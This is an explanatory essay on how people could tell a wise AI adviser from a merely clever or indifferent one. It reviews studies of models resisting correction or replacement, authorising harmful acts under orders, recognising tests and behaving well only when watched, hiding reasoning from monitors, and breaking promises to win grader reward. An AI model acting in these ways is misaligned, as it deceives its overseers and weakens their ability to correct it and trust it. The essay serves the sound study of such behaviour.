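A wise machine would know that a faulty machine could be just as confident and give the government the same assurances. So it might support a rule that every machine stops when told to, much as a careful driver supports breath tests for everyone. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to put human oversight first for a similar reason. But with 50,000 lives at stake, a machine that was sure of its own values could still decide to make an exception.

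### Virtue and subordination

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, argue that good character makes an agent less willing to accept correction. They draw on Aristotle and his modern followers, who think that rational agents flourish by pursuing excellence in their own projects, with a sense of their own worth. Such an agent expects a good reason before it lets anyone interfere with its work. People admire this trait in one another, but if a superintelligence had it, humans would no longer have the final decision.

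Designers could instead build an agent that takes all its goals from humans. Del Pinal and colleagues think this would harm the agent if AI systems can have well-being. It would also make the agent easier to misuse, because it would obey bad orders.

They tested the idea by writing a constitution for each kind of agent. Under the virtuous agent's constitution, an assistant should judge instructions on their merits and refuse to take part in its own degradation. Under the subordinate agent's, which is based on Aristotle's infamous account of the "natural slave", it should leave ultimate goals to humans. A model answered a set of prompts, then criticised and rewrote its answers using one of the constitutions. The researchers fine-tuned models on the rewritten answers and trained a control model only on ordinary helpful answers.

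In one test, the researchers asked each model whether it would say any of 779 statements about matters such as power and human oversight. In another, the model worked in an office and read emails announcing a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it. In a third, an employer told it to authorise something the company's expert had called unlawful or unsafe. The table shows how often each model gave the response the researchers counted as risky or harmful.

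| Test | Base model | Control | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the risky answer about a statement | Qwen3.5-35B | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% |
| | Mistral Large | 60.3% | 51.1% | 35.6% |
| Acted against a decision that affected it | Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| | Mistral Large | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Authorised the harmful act | Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
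| | Mistral Large | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

The subordinate models resisted less but did more harm when ordered to, as Del Pinal and colleagues predicted. The virtuous models were still unreliable. In one scenario, a company decides to launch a new drug even after its chief medical officer warns that it may seriously harm about 3% of patients. The virtuous Qwen model released the drug in 48.3% of runs.

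The evidence that virtue makes models more resistant is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first two tests, the virtuous models were no more resistant than the controls. They were more resistant in a fourth test, which the researchers ran only on Qwen. Another model played a colleague who pressed the tested model over several turns to give up something, such as its authority to act without approval. On a scale from 1 to 10, the virtuous model's resistance averaged 5.95, the control's 4.83 and the subordinate model's 3.85. In a much smaller model that already had ordinary safety training, further training in virtue raised the share of risky answers from 32.3% to 52.9%, while subordinate training cut it to 14.6%.

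Some of the resistance may come from the wording of the virtuous constitution, which tells a model to resist certain kinds of pressure. To check this, Del Pinal and colleagues trained another Qwen model on short instructions such as "Be virtuous". This model acted against decisions in 43.7% of runs, still well above the subordinate model's 29.3%. It therefore seems to have learned in earlier training that virtue includes some willingness to push back.

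The researchers also count many behaviors as risky, including saying that one would like to be more creative and emailing a manager to ask them to reconsider a decision. They use "existential risk" for traits that would give a very powerful AI more independence and more ability to control people, whatever its goals. They accept that a virtuous superintelligence might choose to let humans flourish, but argue that the choice would no longer be entirely ours.

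In the famine, though, objecting to the order to stop is very different from preventing anyone from carrying it out. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test a constitution that asks for both good character and acceptance of correction, as Anthropic's does. An agent with both would tell the new government that it expected 50,000 people to die, refuse to help close the clinics, and let the government switch it off.

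## How could people tell a wise system from a clever one?

The government would want to know which of the four kinds of machine it had before putting one in charge of famine relief. It couldn't find out by asking, because the indifferent system knows what a benevolent one would say and expects to gain by saying it.

People also can't tell whether a machine is wise by whether they disagree with it. Suppose it recommends building irrigation first, the plan under which the most people die now and the fewest die overall. A minister who plans only as far as the next election may find this callous, but a foolish machine's advice might shock him just as much. People who trust a machine only when they already agree with it can't learn from a better judge than themselves, though treating shocking advice as a sign of depth would let any crank fool them.

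An observation helps to tell two kinds of system apart only if one kind is more likely to produce it. Suppose the government thinks its machine is equally likely to be wise or merely clever, and that a wise machine would give a humble, well-reasoned answer 95% of the time and a merely clever one 90% of the time. Such an answer should raise the government's estimate that the machine is wise only from 50% to about 51%. If a merely clever machine could manage such an answer only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 90%. As clever machines get better at sounding wise, the same answer becomes weaker evidence.

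### Good answers to moral questions

Language models already sound wise to many people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated a model's explanations of why acts were wrong above explanations by people with no special training in ethics, although the model failed to pass as human.

A paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguishes moral performance from moral competence (described in UAB Reporter, 2026). A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that matter morally. A system that performs well without being competent may fail when the questions change, like a student who has memorised the marking scheme.

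Models' training data includes most of the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them, so the paper recommends testing with unfamiliar cases and small changes of detail. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. A competent system would change its answer if the question mentioned the party, but not if it only moved the lie from Monday to Tuesday. It would also give the same answer however the question was phrased. Some models have given opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

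Tests like these can expose a system that imitates what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the "surface form" of moral reasoning. They are less useful for detecting the indifferent system, which has its own reasons to notice every morally relevant detail.

### Do people expect intelligent machines to be kind?

Myers and Everett tested whether people assume that an intelligent machine is also moral. They ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

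The four pilot experiments varied the AI's intelligence in several ways. Some participants read experts' optimistic or pessimistic forecasts about AI, or a description of an AI that was good or bad at vaccine research. Others rated an AI comparable to current models, then read that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent. In all four pilots, participants expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral.

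The five main experiments compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In the first, participants read that experts had found one of them to have extremely high or very low intelligence, and then rated that one's morality from 1 to 7. The description of intelligence accounted for about 12% of the variation in these ratings. The effect also worked in reverse, with a description of high or low morality accounting for about 15% of the variation in ratings of intelligence. In the second experiment, OmegaAI and Tom both went from very low to superhuman intelligence, OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning and Tom by taking a pill. Expected morality rose by about 1.1 points for OmegaAI and 0.2 for Tom.

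In everyday speech, "intelligent" can suggest good judgement, which might explain these results. So for the last three experiments, Myers and Everett told participants that the word meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. They asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act is wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair).

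People still expected the cleverer agent to care more. In the first of these three experiments, the description of the agent's intelligence accounted for 50% of the variation in ratings of moral competence, 16% in moral motivation, 19% in trust and almost none in danger. The table shows the effects of a jump in intelligence in the other two experiments. One group rated the agent before and after the jump, and their figures are changes on the seven-point scale, calculated from the study's statistical model. Another group said directly how much the jump would change each quality. Their figures are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

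| Quality | OmegaAI, before and after | Tom, before and after | OmegaAI, asked directly | Tom, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.5 | +2.4 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Moral motivation | +1.8 | +0.8 | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | +2.0 | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Danger | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.46 | +0.20 |

The results for danger are mixed. When participants rated OmegaAI before and after the jump, it seemed slightly less dangerous afterward, though the evidence was weak. When they were asked directly, it seemed more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a more intelligent machine to be better able to do harm but less inclined to, and that these expectations have opposite effects on how dangerous it seems. In the last experiment, participants who expected a bigger rise in moral motivation also expected more trustworthiness and less danger.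 An expected rise in moral competence wasn't similarly reassuring once the researchers took motivation into account.

The participants were mostly British and answered questions about imaginary agents, so the experiments don't show how far they would rely on a real machine. In several experiments, OmegaAI started out with very low intelligence. People may think such a machine is too simple to want anything, so some of the rise in moral motivation may come from its starting to have motives at all. The pilots that began with an AI like current models suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The questions about motivation also included one about being unbiased, and a person can think a machine is unbiased without thinking it is kind.

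Even so, a company that advertises a superintelligent product may get credit for good intentions that it never claimed. President Trump's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" could extend that credit to ordinary software. Nobody in these experiments saw the label on a real product, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The word might also alarm people. Myers and Everett mainly worry that people who think smarter machines are automatically safer will stop demanding the safety work that makes current models behave well.

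### Why a persuasive machine can seem wise

People may also mistake a good argument for good judgement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which an AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and did about eight hours of paid research. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

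The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, the models made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims apparently helped too. When a larger share of the claims was false, listeners were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

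In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised about 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers, and people rated it as more empathetic. It had instructions to raise money, so the rating doesn't show whether it cared about children.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. A minister deciding whether to resettle 400,000 herders might be harder to persuade. But he might also consult his adviser every day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

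A leader can't tell a wise adviser from a clever one by how convinced he feels, because either could convince him. He could limit the adviser to three short claims and have officials check each one before the next meeting. This would remove most of the advantage of making many claims, but three true claims can still mislead if the adviser leaves out a fourth.

### When a system knows it is being tested

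People can test what a machine does instead of relying on its account of itself, but a machine that recognises a test may behave well only then, like a restaurant that cleans its kitchen only for inspections. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research with OpenAI, describes training OpenAI's o3 not to break rules secretly. After the training, o3 secretly broke rules in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But it also mentioned more often that it was being tested, in 4.5% of cases instead of 2.3%, and further experiments showed that it misbehaved less when it reasoned that it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests.

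Training that aims only to improve a model's abilities can also make it mention being tested more often. In one such run, the share of cases in which the model did so rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

Such mentions are a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's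 alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Researchers learn much of this by reading the reasoning that models write before they act, which may be getting harder. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

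OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. But if Astra's reasoning reveals less, an investigator is less likely to learn why it behaved better than Sol in routine work. OpenAI says the findings show that it is important to develop ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

### Evidence of good judgement

People could check an adviser's track record on questions whose answers are now known. The most useful cases are those where it disagreed with human experts, because only those can show that it knows better than they do. If it was right in 16 of 20 such disagreements, luck would be a poor explanation, since coin flips would do that well less than 1% of the time.

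A track record takes a long time to build, and it may be poor evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an adviser has made 300 recommendations and none has ended in catastrophe. Even if future recommendations are similar, people can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a hundred will end in catastrophe. A track record may never settle questions about values. In forty years, people will know whether the irrigation prevented a famine, but they may still disagree about whether it justified the deaths it caused.

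Examiners can also look at what an adviser notices. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests of moral judgement give a model a neat scenario in which the important facts already stand out. They propose testing whether a model can find those facts, weigh them, and recognise when it needs more information. For example, an examiner could bury the herders' objection to the dam in a long report on cattle prices and see whether the adviser asks why they object. But an examiner can reward only insights he recognises, so he might mark down a machine wiser than him for its best ones.

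One remedy is to use judges who start from different values. The government could show the same advice to a herder, an economist, a doctor and a priest. If all four thought the advice had weighed their concerns fairly, it would be hard to explain their agreement as flattery of any one of them. All four must see the same text, because a language model might otherwise give each judge a different answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model can argue from several incompatible moral standpoints.

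Relying on agreement among judges favours vague advice, which gives them little to object to. Judges with different values can also share a mistake, as most citizens of an ancient Greek city did about slavery.

### Evidence of good motives

An adviser could pass all of these tests without caring about anyone, because an indifferent adviser would also have reason to build a good record. To learn about motives, researchers need situations in which a caring adviser and an indifferent one would act differently.

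One such situation is when the machine thinks nobody is watching. If it steals from the relief fund only when it thinks the auditors have gone home, people learn that its honesty depends on being watched. They learn less if it behaves well, because it may have suspected a trap or be waiting for a bigger opportunity. Researchers also have to watch in secret, and as models get better at recognising tests, fewer of them will believe that they are alone. Even a machine that behaves the same whether or not it is watched might have a bad goal and pursue it openly.

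*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does whatever it thinks the grading program will reward. The researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

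The model came from late in an o3 training run that included no safety training. It broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If it had been following OpenAI's leaders, the pattern would have been reversed, and if it had valued honesty for its own sake, it would have kept its promise in both cases. A version from earlier in the run broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

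This is better evidence about motives than good conduct alone, but it concerns only one motive. It doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised such choices as tests and sided with users or developers for that reason.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple statistical test of this activity could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, whatever the models said. Researchers might look for signs of deceit or concern in a similar way, but they would need access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack, and examples they already knew to be deceitful or sincere. A test that worked on those examples might fail on a new model or a subtler lie.

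The indifferent system also represents the herders' welfare, so researchers would have to do more than find that representation in a machine. They would have to change it and see what happened to the machine's decisions. Li and colleagues describe similar work, in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how safely it behaved. If a machine stopped feeding the herders once researchers suppressed its expectation that anyone would find out, it had probably been feeding them for its reputation. If it carried on, that would be some evidence that it cared, as long as the researchers had suppressed the right thing.
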